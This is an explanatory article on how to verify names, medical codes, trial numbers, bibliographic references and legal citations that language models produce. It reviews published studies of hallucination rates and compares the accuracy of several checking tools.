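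In *From Knowledge Generation to Knowledge Verification* (2025), Hamed, Crimi and colleagues asked ChatGPT for thousands of pairs linking a disease to a drug, symptom or gene, then looked up each term in a specialised vocabulary. Exact matching found 89.5% of the drug names, and adding synonyms raised this to 91.4%. For the diseases in the drug pairs, the share rose from 93.4% to 97.6%. For symptoms, it rose from only 49.3% to 61.1%, partly because ChatGPT used everyday phrases such as "sad mood" where the vocabulary has "depression". The researchers call the remaining terms "unverified" and don't count how many were fabricated, so their figures don't give the precision or recall of this check.

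The figures allow a rough estimate of how many false alarms to expect. If all the unmatched drug names were real, the vocabulary would cover 91.4% of real names. If 1% of the drug names in another text were fabricated and the check caught all of them, only about 11% of the flagged names would be fabricated. Under the same assumptions, coverage for diseases would be 97.6%, and about 30% of the flagged names would be fabricated. These percentages might be lower for ordinary text, because Hamed and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for terms from these vocabularies.

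Real names can also pass the check when the sentence that pairs them makes no sense. ChatGPT, for example, paired asthma with zidovudine, an HIV drug, and high cholesterol with fluoxetine, an antidepressant.

Hamed and Rocha (2026), in *Protocol for evaluating ChatGPT in biomedical association generation and verification*, tried to solve the problem with symptoms. Their system finds the 30 vocabulary terms closest in meaning to each symptom, and seven language models then vote on the best one. The system matched all 10,000 symptoms, although for 23% of them fewer than four models agreed. Hamed and Rocha conclude that this "reduced hallucination to zero" in their test. But a system that always finds a match can't flag an invented symptom, and they didn't include any in the test. The method is useful for normalising names already known to be real.

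*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) scored a model's diagnoses of rare diseases by matching each predicted name to an Orphanet entry and excluding any name that had no match. This would drop an invented disease from the evaluation, along with real diseases that the search failed to find. Counting the unmatched names separately would have kept a record of them.

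The most detailed figures concern codes and come from *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on assigning SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. When the models wrote codes from memory, between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes were missing from the March 2025 American release. Some of the missing codes were outdated or came from another edition, such as the British one, rather than being fabricated. Codes for rare conditions were only slightly more likely to be missing than codes for common ones, so checking only rare conditions would miss most of the errors.

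Many of the codes that did exist were wrong. In one test, Born and colleagues gave the models the exact phrases to code. About 86% of the codes from Claude Opus 4.6 existed, but only 45% of all its codes were correct. Checking only that each code existed would therefore have let through about 41 wrong codes in every 100. The share of correct codes depends on an answer key that Born and colleagues built partly with their own company's software, which they acknowledge favours their product. The share of codes that don't exist doesn't depend on the key.

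Born and colleagues also tried giving the models five existing codes to choose from for each phrase. This almost eliminated nonexistent codes, with none from GPT-5.2 and one from each Claude model, but the models still gave many phrases the wrong code. Claude Opus 4.6's precision in assigning the right code was 20%, and its recall was 25%, down from 68% and 55% in a test where it found the phrases itself and wrote the codes from memory. The overlap between its labelled text and the answer key's rose, but only from 9% to 15%.

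## Checking trial numbers and other identifiers

Identifiers such as trial numbers and diagnosis codes are easier to check than names, because they have a fixed form and usually come from a single register. There are three tests, and it makes sense to run the cheapest first:

1. Format: does the identifier follow the register's rules?
2. Resolution: does the register have an entry for it?
3. Content: is that entry about the same thing as the text?

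### Format and check digits

A format test needs only a search pattern. Many countries have trial registers with their own number formats, so the NCT pattern alone will miss some numbers. *ctELM* (2026), a paper on model-written trial abstracts, uses a pattern for every format that appeared in the World Health Organization's combined trial database in February 2025.

Some identifiers end in a check digit, which anyone can calculate from the other digits. CAS numbers, which identify chemical substances, have a simple rule. Leave out the check digit, multiply the last remaining digit by 1, the one before it by 2 and so on, and add up the results. The total must end in the check digit. Metformin's CAS number is 657-24-9, and

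4×1 + 2×2 + 7×3 + 5×4 + 6×5 = 79,

which ends in 9, as it should. If a model swapped two digits and wrote 657-42-9, the total would be 81, so the number would fail the test.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Check digit? |
|---|---|---|
| CAS number | Chemical substance | Yes |
| ORCID | Researcher | Yes (can be an X) |
| SNOMED CT code | Clinical term | Yes |
| LOINC code | Laboratory test or other measurement | Yes |
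| ISBN | Book | Yes (can be an X in older ones) |
| NCT number | Clinical trial | No |
| PMID | Article in PubMed | No |
| DOI | Publication | No |
| ICD-10-CM code | Diagnosis | No |
| CPT code | Medical procedure | No |

Failing the check-digit test is strong evidence of an error. But a random CAS number passes one time in ten, and a random ORCID one time in eleven, so a pass is weak evidence that the identifier exists.

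The check digit works very well for SNOMED CT. When Born and colleagues had models write codes from memory, between 19% and 55% of the distinct codes were missing from the American release, depending on the model and the task. Between 19% and 54% broke the format rules, nearly always because the check digit was wrong. A format test would have caught almost all the nonexistent codes without a lookup. The paper's conclusion puts the badly formed codes at only about a third of the erroneous ones, which doesn't match its tables. Among the nonexistent codes, the check digit was right less often than the one time in ten expected from random guessing. Perhaps many were real codes with one digit changed, an error that check digits are designed to catch.

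A code that fails the format test may still be real in another vocabulary. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote LOINC codes when instructed to use SNOMED CT. For MCV, a blood measurement, it gave the correct LOINC code, 787-2, but also 33728-7, which is the code for the largest dimension of a tumour.

### Dead numbers from before language models

NCT numbers have no check digit, so the next step is to look them up. If the lookup works but finds no entry, the mistake may still be a person's rather than a language model's. Carlisle (2020), in *Non-existent ClinicalTrials.gov identifiers in abstracts indexed by PubMed*, measured how often such numbers appeared before chatbots were widely used. In October 2019 Carlisle downloaded the abstracts of clinical trial articles published since the start of 2003, extracted the trial numbers automatically and looked each one up. Of 38,001 numbers, 215 (0.6%) had no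 entry in the register. Carlisle took this as a sign that journals don't always check articles against the register before publishing them.

The error rate was much higher in billing records. *Validation of a Population-Based Data Source* examined trial numbers on cancer patients' 2014–2016 claims to Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people. Of the 32,950 distinct pairs of a patient and a trial number, 13.3% had a number that matched no trial, and another 5.6% had a placeholder such as 99999999.

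A failed lookup is therefore not proof that a model invented the number. As with a misspelt drug name, the article or record the model was summarising will show whether it copied the error.

Some identifiers also stop working after a model has learned them. About 4% to 5% of the distinct SNOMED CT codes in Born and colleagues' tests were real but inactive, so a lookup should report an entry's status as well as whether it exists. Web links go out of date even more often. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 10.1% of the links from OpenAI's research agent didn't work, mostly because they had gone stale. It classes only 3.5% of the agent's links as invented.

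### The chance that an invented number resolves

The opposite error is an invented number that happens to belong to a real trial. For a number picked at random, the chance of this is

p = entries in the register / highest number issued

According to the register's own *Trends, Charts, and Maps* (2024), ClinicalTrials.gov held 492,685 studies on 25 April 2024. MedDeviceGuide (2026), citing the register's statistics, gives 593,334 for 10 July 2026. That is growth of about 125 studies a day, which would bring the total to roughly 611,000 by 1 December 2026. A trial first posted that day has the number NCT07966140, according to The Priority Review's *New Phase 3 trials registered, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), so the highest number issued is close to 7.97 million. This gives

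p ≈ 611,000 / 7,970,000 ≈ 0.077

A randomly invented number in that range has about an 8% chance of belonging to a real trial, so a lookup would catch about 92% of such numbers.

For PubMed, the National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical articles, the same calculation gives a very different result. In early 2024 PubMed held roughly 36.5 million records, and its record numbers (PMIDs) ran to about 38 million. A PMID's existence is almost no evidence that it is the right one, because an invented PMID in that range has about a 96% chance of belonging to a real article. A lookup would catch only about four in 100 invented PMIDs.

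The 8% for trials may be too low, though, because models don't pick numbers at random. Their errors with CPT codes, the American billing codes for medical procedures, are evidence of this. About 11,000 of the 100,000 possible five-digit numbers are CPT codes, so a random number would be a real code about one time in nine. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave models the descriptions of 3,673 CPT codes and asked for the codes. Of GPT-4's wrong answers, 94% were real codes, as were 55% of those from Llama 2, the weakest model. The most common wrong answer from nearly every model was 84120, the code for a urine test for porphyrins.

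If models confuse trial numbers in the same way, far more than 8% of their wrong numbers will resolve. Models remember many real trial numbers and can easily attach one to the wrong trial. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) described 675 cancer trials to four models without giving the titles or numbers, and the models supplied the exact NCT number for between 43% and 69% of the trials.

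### Comparing the record with the text

The decisive test is to compare the title, drug and condition in the record with those in the text. If the register held 100 trials of a drug for a particular condition, the chance that a random number would belong to one of them would be 100 in 7.97 million, or about one in 80,000. A number invented at random will therefore almost never pass.

For example, suppose a model writes: "Alexion has registered a Phase 3 trial of gefurulimab in ocular myasthenia gravis (NCT07966140)." The number has the right format, and ClinicalTrials.gov has an entry for it. The record, as The Priority Review summarises it, differs from the sentence in every detail but one:

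| | Model's sentence | Record for NCT07966140 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Alexion | Boehringer Ingelheim |
| Drug | Gefurulimab | Tenecteplase, ASA |
| Condition | Ocular myasthenia gravis | Acute ischaemic stroke |
| Phase | 3 | 3 |

The matching phase means little, because thousands of trials are in Phase 3. The number is a misattributed entity.

The next step is to search the register for the drug and condition in the model's sentence. Here the search should find a real trial, because Alexion registered one in the same week, and the fix is to replace the number. If the search finds nothing, the model might have invented the trial itself.

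A few things complicate the comparison:

- The same drug can have several names. The record's "ASA" is aspirin, so a program that compares spellings would report a mismatch. Both names need normalising first.
- A company may run several trials of one drug for one condition. The title, or the trial's acronym if it has one, then has to decide.
- Records change. ClinicalTrials.gov replaces the planned number of participants with the actual number once a trial ends. In Fezzi's sample, the median trial that stopped early had enrolled only 47% of the planned number. A model that gives the older figure may be quoting an earlier version of the record, and the register keeps every version, so you can check.

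Comparing conditions doesn't seem to produce many false alarms. The Medicare study compared the trial with the patient's diagnosis in the 10,170 pairs whose number belonged to a cancer trial that tested a treatment or other intervention, and the two matched in 96.4% of them. Even if the numbers in the other pairs were all correct, the comparison would have wrongly flagged only 3.6%.

A sentence can be false even if its trial number passes this test. *Benchmarking ChatGPT-4 on a radiation oncology in-training exam* reports that ChatGPT-3.5 cited the results of NSABP B-51/RTOG 1204, a real trial whose results had not yet been published. When a model reports a trial's findings, it's worth checking that the trial has published results.

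### How often models invent trial numbers

Very few published studies examine trial numbers in model-written text, and none appears to have counted how many NCT numbers are nonexistent or belong to the wrong trial.

Fezzi's experiment comes closest, although its purpose was to test whether models that seem to predict a trial's outcome are actually recalling it. Each model received a trial's design, including its drugs, condition and eligibility rules, and had to indicate whether it recognised the trial and, if so, give the name, NCT number and outcome.

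| Model | Trials it claimed to recognise | Trials with the exact number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 604 | 468 (69%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 616 | 426 (63%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 671 | 313 (46%) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 615 | 289 (43%) |

DeepSeek claimed to recognise almost every trial but gave the right number for fewer than half. In the other cases, it may have left the number blank, given another trial's number or invented one. Fezzi doesn't report how often each happened but is releasing every reply, so somebody could find out by looking up the wrong numbers.

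The 675 trials were also probably an easy set, because all were Phase 3 cancer trials with results in the register. Models may well reproduce fewer numbers from memory for early-stage trials or trials without posted results.

### How often models invent medical codes

Soroush and colleagues ran the largest of the early tests on billing and diagnosis codes. In December 2023 they gave four models the official descriptions of more than 27,000 codes from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and asked for the code that matched each one. The set included codes from CPT and two versions of the International Classification of Diseases, ICD-9-CM and its successor ICD-10-CM.

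The paper reports fabricated codes as a share of the wrong answers, which makes them hard to compare with other figures. For GPT-4, 18.5% of the wrong ICD-10-CM codes were fabricated, and 65.8% of all its ICD-10-CM codes were wrong, so about 12% of all its answers were fabricated. The same conversion for the other models and code systems gives these shares of all answers:

| Model | ICD-9-CM | ICD-10-CM | CPT |
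|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Gemini Pro | 10% | 36% | 14% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 45% | 30% | 44% |

Looking up whether each code exists would have missed most of the errors. GPT-4 gave the exact ICD-10-CM code for 34% of the descriptions and a nonexistent code for 12%. The remaining 54% were real codes that didn't match the description exactly. Two doctors reviewed a sample of 200 codes, weighted towards common ones, and judged 11% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM answers equivalent to the right code and another 13% correct but too general.

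These models are nearly three years old, and they had no search tool or list of codes. The test was also artificial, because a doctor's note rarely contains a code's official description. Mount Sinai cautioned that models might do worse in practice.

When Born and colleagues tested newer models, 11% to 19% of the SNOMED CT codes the models wrote from memory didn't exist. These models look no better than GPT-4 did on ICD-10-CM, but the two studies can't show whether models have improved, because SNOMED CT is a much larger vocabulary and the task was harder.

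The phrases that most often led to nonexistent codes were short abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV and RDW. Born and colleagues listed the 100 phrases with the most nonexistent codes for each model and task. The answer key had a valid code for at least half the phrases on every list, so the lack of a real code wasn't the only reason the models invented them.

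## Checking references against bibliographic databases

A reference contains a title, one or more authors, a journal and often an identifier such as a DOI, and a model can get some of these right and invent the rest. No single database lists every publication, so checkers usually search several for a similar paper, then decide whether it is close enough to count as a match.

### From reference to verdict

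The first step is to split the reference into its fields, using search patterns or a language model. If a program puts the journal's name in the title field, a title search may find nothing even for a real paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of papers from computational linguistics conferences, lists such failures as a cause of false alarms but notes that they rarely affect several references in a row. Several unmatched references in a row are therefore more suspicious than a single one.

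The next step is to find candidates, which are database records that might describe the same paper. If the reference includes a DOI or a PMID, the checker looks that up first and compares the record with the rest of the reference, as with a trial number. Otherwise, the checker searches for the title. Besides Crossref and PubMed, researchers often use OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, and two search engines for papers, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar. Even medical references need a broad search. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models for references to support biomedical passages, and a search of OpenAlex found 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature among those references.

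The program then scores how similar each candidate is to the reference and accepts the best one if its score reaches a threshold. If none does, the reference needs a wider search, for example of publishers' websites and library catalogues, and then a person has to judge it.

### How the score can go wrong

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, used this method on 69,557 references from ten models, searching Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Each candidate received a score from 0 to 100:

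score = 60 × title + 20 × authors + 20 × year

Each of the three terms runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). The title term is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined. A score of 80 or more made a match "confirmed", and a score from 65 to 79 made it "probable". Anything lower counted as hallucinated.

Comparing titles by the words they share can fail, as two examples with made-up titles show. Suppose a real paper is called "Safety of atorvastatin in children with diabetes", and a model cites "Safety of rosuvastatin in children with diabetes", which doesn't exist, with the real paper's authors and year. The two titles share six of their eight distinct words. Now suppose a second real paper is called "Statins in children with diabetes: a randomised trial at six Swedish hospitals", and the model cites it correctly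 but leaves out everything after the colon. The shortened title has only five of the full title's twelve words, so the fabricated title is a closer match to a real one than the correct citation is.

| Reference | Title | Authors | Year | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented paper on rosuvastatin | 60 × 6/8 = 45 | 20 | 20 | 85 | Confirmed |
| Real trial without its subtitle | 60 × 5/12 = 25 | 20 | 20 | 65 | Probable |

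The fabricated reference passes, and the real one barely avoids the lowest category. A weighted sum also lets one field make up for another, so an exact title with the right year scores 80 even if every author is wrong.

Setting a separate threshold for each field prevents a close match on one field from compensating for a poor match on another. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) accepted a match only if the title similarity was at least 0.90, the author similarity was at least 0.50, and the first author's surname was identical. This rule rejects a real title with the wrong first author, but it can still accept one with some invented co-authors.

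A strict title threshold doesn't solve the rosuvastatin problem either. Topaz and colleagues compared titles letter by letter and also required a similarity of 0.90. On their measure, the two statin titles score 0.94 because the drug names share the ending "-vastatin", while the real title without its subtitle scores only 0.60 against the full title. A person therefore reviewed every candidate that passed the threshold, to rule out similar titles that belonged to different papers. A simple remedy is to compare the cited title with both the full real title and the part before the colon, and to have a person check any match in which a drug, disease or number differs.

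### What the ten models' rates measure

Naser reports hallucination rates from 11.4% to 56.8%, counting every reference that scored below 80 as hallucinated, including the "probable" matches. A second set of rates counts only references that scored below 65.

| Model | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
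| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The threshold affects the models' ranking as well as their rates. Llama 4 Maverick moves from fourth place to second, and Kimi K2.5 falls from sixth to last.

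The study's validation supports the lower threshold. Naser used GPT-4.1-mini with web search to look for 75 references from each category. The model classified all 75 confirmed references as real, along with 71 of the 75 probable ones and 8 of the 75 in the lowest category. The probable matches were therefore nearly all real papers, yet Naser counts them as hallucinated in the main rates, where they make up 16,939 of the 29,028 hallucinated references.

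You can use the validation to estimate how many references were really fabricated. If 4 in 75 of the probable matches and 67 in 75 of the 12,089 lowest-scoring references were fabricated, the total is

16,939 × 4/75 + 12,089 × 67/75 ≈ 11,700

That is about 17% of all references, compared with 41.7% under the main definition, so only about 40% of the references scoring below 80 were fabricated. The estimate is rough because the samples were small and the judge was a language model, but the main rates are clearly much too high to be fabrication rates.

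The comparison between old and new papers has another problem. When Naser asked for recent advances, 74.1% of the references counted as hallucinated, against 55.0% for requests for the most important and influential papers on a topic. The overall rate is 41.7%, which is lower than both, so the collection must also include a large third group with an even lower rate.

The paper's appendix suggests that group came from prompts that supplied a list of candidate papers and told the model to choose five. Naser doesn't give the number of references behind the two percentages, but the reported significance test is consistent with about 23,000 in total if the two groups were similar in size. In that case, about 30% of the remaining 46,500 references would count as hallucinated. That is surprisingly high for titles that models only had to copy, and failed matching may explain much of it.

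The rates for the ten models therefore mix references written from memory with references chosen from a list. As a measure of recall from memory, the rates are biased downward by this mixing and upward by the threshold of 80. The direction of the difference is more believable than its size, because all ten models did worse on recent papers, which are less likely to appear in their training data.

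Naser also concludes that hallucinated citations are "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", because none of 3,030 responses to a control prompt contained a citation. The control prompt told the models not to cite any papers, so this result shows only that they followed the instruction. The prompts that asked for references from memory told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight, which may have led them to invent some.

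### Filters that need no database

A reference is more likely to be real if several models independently give it. In Naser's collection, 16.5% of titles given by only one model matched a database record, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. References that a model repeated when given the same prompt were also more likely to match. Those it gave in only one of three runs matched 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave in at least two.

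The figures for agreement between models may be too favourable if they include the prompts with a supplied list, because models would then have agreed on many titles by choosing from the same real papers. Even without this problem, agreement doesn't prove that a reference is real, since all five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 software package names. References seem to vary more than package names, perhaps because a title has many more words to get wrong.

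These filters also discard many real references, and the experiment by Mobini and colleagues can be used to estimate how many. They asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, once with low reasoning effort and once with high. About 7,300 of the 20,000 low-effort references also appeared in the high-effort lists. Roughly 89% of these repeated references matched a database record, compared with 72% of the others. Keeping only the repeated references would have improved accuracy but discarded about 9,100 of the 15,651 that matched.

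The discarded papers would probably be the less famous ones. In Naser's study, the typical confirmed reference had several hundred citations or more, while the typical paper in the same fields had between 50 and 100. A filter based on agreement is likely to strengthen that bias, which makes it a poor choice for a literature review on a narrow subject.

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of the reference. It uses 27 features, such as title length, number of authors, year and whether there is a DOI. References that counted as hallucinated had shorter author lists and included "et al." less often (5%, against 22% of confirmed ones). The best version had an AUC of 0.876. When Naser trained it on references from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth, the average AUC fell to 0.834, ranging from 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5.

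The classifier learned from labels based on the threshold of 80, so most of its examples of hallucinated references were probably real papers with incomplete details. Its strongest features describe the authors and the year, which also account for 40 of the 100 points in the score used to assign those labels. It may therefore be detecting incomplete references as much as fabricated ones. It is still useful for deciding which references to look up first, and Naser estimates that it could avoid 40% to 60% of database searches. But adding "et al." to a fabricated reference would make it look more genuine to the classifier.

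### References in medicine

In *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature* (2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek in the second half of 2025. They gave each system the abstracts of 40 recent articles from four leading medical journals and asked for ten key references per article, for a total of 2,000 across the five systems. They searched for every reference by hand. A reference earned one point each for a correct DOI, PMID and Google Scholar link, and another if it appeared in the article's own reference list.

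The "complete miss rate", the share of references that scored zero, was 47.8% overall and ranged from 11.2% for Grok to 78.5% for Gemini. The overall figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of references that were fabricated. A fabricated reference would normally score zero, but so would a real and relevant paper if its identifiers and link were wrong and the original article didn't cite it.

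The counts for individual fields are easier to interpret. Only about 31% of the references had the correct DOI and 19% had the correct PMID. Before checking the identifiers, Gao and colleagues also asked each system to confirm them. Many were still wrong, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the request helped.

Topaz and colleagues distinguished fabricated references from real ones with wrong details. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply the missing reference, including its title, authors, journal, year and identifier. A reference counted as fabricated if its title matched nothing in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated. The share ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model, and was 35.3% among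 the five models released in 2026.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and fabricated 13.0%, so it would rank ahead of Opus if only the references given were counted. All the rates may be higher than in ordinary writing, because 50 of the 69 passages came from published papers in which the missing reference was fabricated, and some of those passages may have had no obvious real source.

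Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it often got the authors wrong. The journal was correct in 97.1% of these references and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors was correct in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was right and the model had invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers about equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of these references and Sonnet in only 28.7%.

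A check that compares titles and first authors would miss nearly all of these invented co-authors. The matched record already contains the correct author list, so the program can find the invented names without a better similarity score. It can then replace the model's list with the correct one and report the change.

More reasoning effort seems to help models give real references. In the experiment by Mobini and colleagues, the share of GPT-5.5's references that matched a record rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort, and the share with no plausible candidate fell from 12.4% to 6.8%. The model had no search tool in either condition. Low-effort averages ranged from 53.3% to 85.6% across fields, so an overall rate is a poor guide to any particular field.

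### Models with web search

Search should make fabrication rarer, since the model can copy a reference from a page instead of recalling it. Small medical studies support this. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* tested answers about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. Reviewers verified all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search system, but classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had no fabricated references, but 34 of its 40 mentioned a guideline too vaguely to look up.

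Longer lists also tend to contain more invented references. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* covered four topics in cardiology, and none of the tools invented a reference when asked for up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%. Nine of these were on a broad, emerging topic for which it had to supply 22 articles, and all ten came after the eleventh reference in a list. If you have time to check only part of a long list, it makes sense to start at the end.

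Language models can get reference details wrong even when they have web search. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash web search and the titles and first authors of 931 real papers. They asked for a complete reference to each paper in BibTeX, a format that reference software can read. Across the three models, 83.6% of the fields were right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones, apparently because the models still relied on memory when they could have copied the details from a web page.

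This test reveals two kinds of error that need different treatment. Sometimes the title, authors and journal were all wrong, which suggests the model had described another paper. In other cases a single field was wrong, such as a page number, and the matching record can supply the correct value. The test doesn't measure fabrication, because every paper was real and the prompt supplied its title.

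Rao and Callison-Burch then tried the second remedy. Their program, clibib, fetches the record from bibliographic services without using a language model, and the model then revises its reference to match. The share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Revision introduced fewer new errors when the models wrote a reference first and revised it in a separate step (a regression rate of 0.8%) than when they searched and revised in one step (4.8%).

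Many search systems cite web addresses instead of papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* counts an address as hallucinated if it doesn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, has no copy. Across the ten systems tested, between 3% and 13% of addresses met that definition. The archive is incomplete, so some of these addresses may once have worked. The two "deep research" agents, which run many searches to write a long report, had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search.

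A tool for testing their own links reduced the share of broken links to below 1% for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5-nano used the same tool but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, in some cases for up to 14 rounds. It is therefore safer to have a program remove failed links than to rely on the model. Someone still has to read the page, because a working link may lead to text that doesn't support the claim.

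### How well the checking tools work

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) compared five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 20 with problems. Some of these references didn't exist, while others had faults such as a wrong DOI or the wrong authors. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

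| Tool | Problem references found | Sound references wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 20 of 20 | 48 of 84 (57%) | 29% |
| CheckIfExist | 19 of 20 | 46 of 84 (55%) | 29% |
| Hallucinator | 17 of 20 | 40 of 84 (48%) | 30% |
| HalRef | 15 of 20 | 62 of 84 (74%) | 19% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 12 of 20 | 26 of 84 (31%) | 32% |

None of the tools is accurate enough to reject references without human review. About 19% of the references had a problem, so flagging references at random would give a precision of about 19%, and HalRef's precision was no higher. RefChecker found every problem but flagged 68 of the 104 references, so a person would still have to check about two thirds of the list.

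The tools disagree with one another, since the number of references they flagged ranges from 38 to 77. Badalova and Mayr also mention "inconsistent verification results", but they give no counts for repeated runs, so their comparison doesn't show how often a tool's result for the same reference changes.

Some of the false alarms arise because HalRef is designed for papers in the layout of one group of conferences, and because HalluCiteChecker searches only local copies of three databases, which mainly cover computer science and physics. Badalova and Mayr also blame errors in extracting references from PDF files and missing details in the databases. With only 20 problem references, small differences between the tools mean little, but false positive rates of 31% to 74% are too high to be due to chance.

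Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, describe a more elaborate system and report much better results. CiteAudit divides the work into stages:

1. One model reads the PDF and extracts the title, authors, journal and web address of each reference.
2. The program compares the reference with those it has already verified and accepts it immediately if it is similar enough.
3. If that fails, the program searches the web, opens the top results and has another model judge whether they describe the same paper.
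4. References that still have no match go to a slower search of Google Scholar, publishers' pages and other scholarly sources.

This design saves time because only difficult references reach the last stage. But the second stage looks risky because it accepts anything with a similarity in meaning above 0.92, so a fabricated title that differs from a verified one by a single drug name might pass without any search.

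Yuan and colleagues tested CiteAudit on two collections. The first contains 3,586 real references and 2,500 that they made by changing the title, authors or other details of real ones. The second contains 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones that they found in real manuscripts. They also tested several general-purpose models.

| System | Altered references found | Real references wrongly flagged, first collection | Faulty references found in manuscripts | Correct references wrongly flagged, second collection |
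|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |

GPT-5.2 flagged no real references in the first collection but almost half of the correct ones in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. Yuan and colleagues describe the results from the two collections as consistent, which is true of CiteAudit and Gemini but not of these two models. A tool's score on artificially altered references is evidently a poor predictor of its performance on real manuscripts.

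CiteAudit reports good results, but they don't measure the detection of fabricated papers alone, because its "fake" category includes real papers with a wrong author, journal or year. It's also unclear which small errors the system will report. One part of the paper requires every field of a correct reference to match exactly, while the instructions for the judging model allow shortened author lists and a difference of up to two years between a preprint and the published version.

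CiteAudit's precision also depends on the share of references that are faulty. In the second collection, 14% were faulty and precision was 75%. If only 1% of the references in a manuscript were faulty, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 16%. No independent group appears to have tested CiteAudit yet, and Badalova and Mayr's comparison didn't include it.

*Hallucination Detector* (2026) is harder to judge because its makers tested it only on fabricated references. It uses a language model to split a reference into fields and then searches Semantic Scholar. Of 100 fabricated references, it labelled 66 as likely hallucinated and 28 as partial matches, and missed six. That is a recall of 94% if a partial match counts as a warning. The test couldn't measure false positives, which were the main weakness of the five tools in the independent comparison.

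### Legal citations

Courts have also received fabricated references. In the 2023 case Mata v. Avianca, the court sanctioned a New York lawyer for filing a document with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. An American case citation gives the parties' names and the volume and page where the decision appears in a series of law reports. For example, "Brown v. Board of Education, 347 U.S. 483" refers to page 483 of volume 347 of the United States Reports.

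The volume and page in a case citation work like an identifier and have the same weakness as a PMID. Almost every page of a law report belongs to some case, so an invented citation can easily lead to a real decision. The check has to compare the parties' names, court and year with those of the decision at that location. If they don't match, searching for the parties' names can show whether the case exists somewhere else.

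In October 2026 Georgia Tech announced the Mellea Legal Requirements Checker, a free tool for checking legal citations. According to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), it extracts the case citations from a document, verifies that each case is real and then checks whether the case supports the text that cites it. Reference checkers that only compare bibliographic details don't do this last step, which matters in court because a real case cited for something it didn't decide can mislead a judge as much as an invented one.

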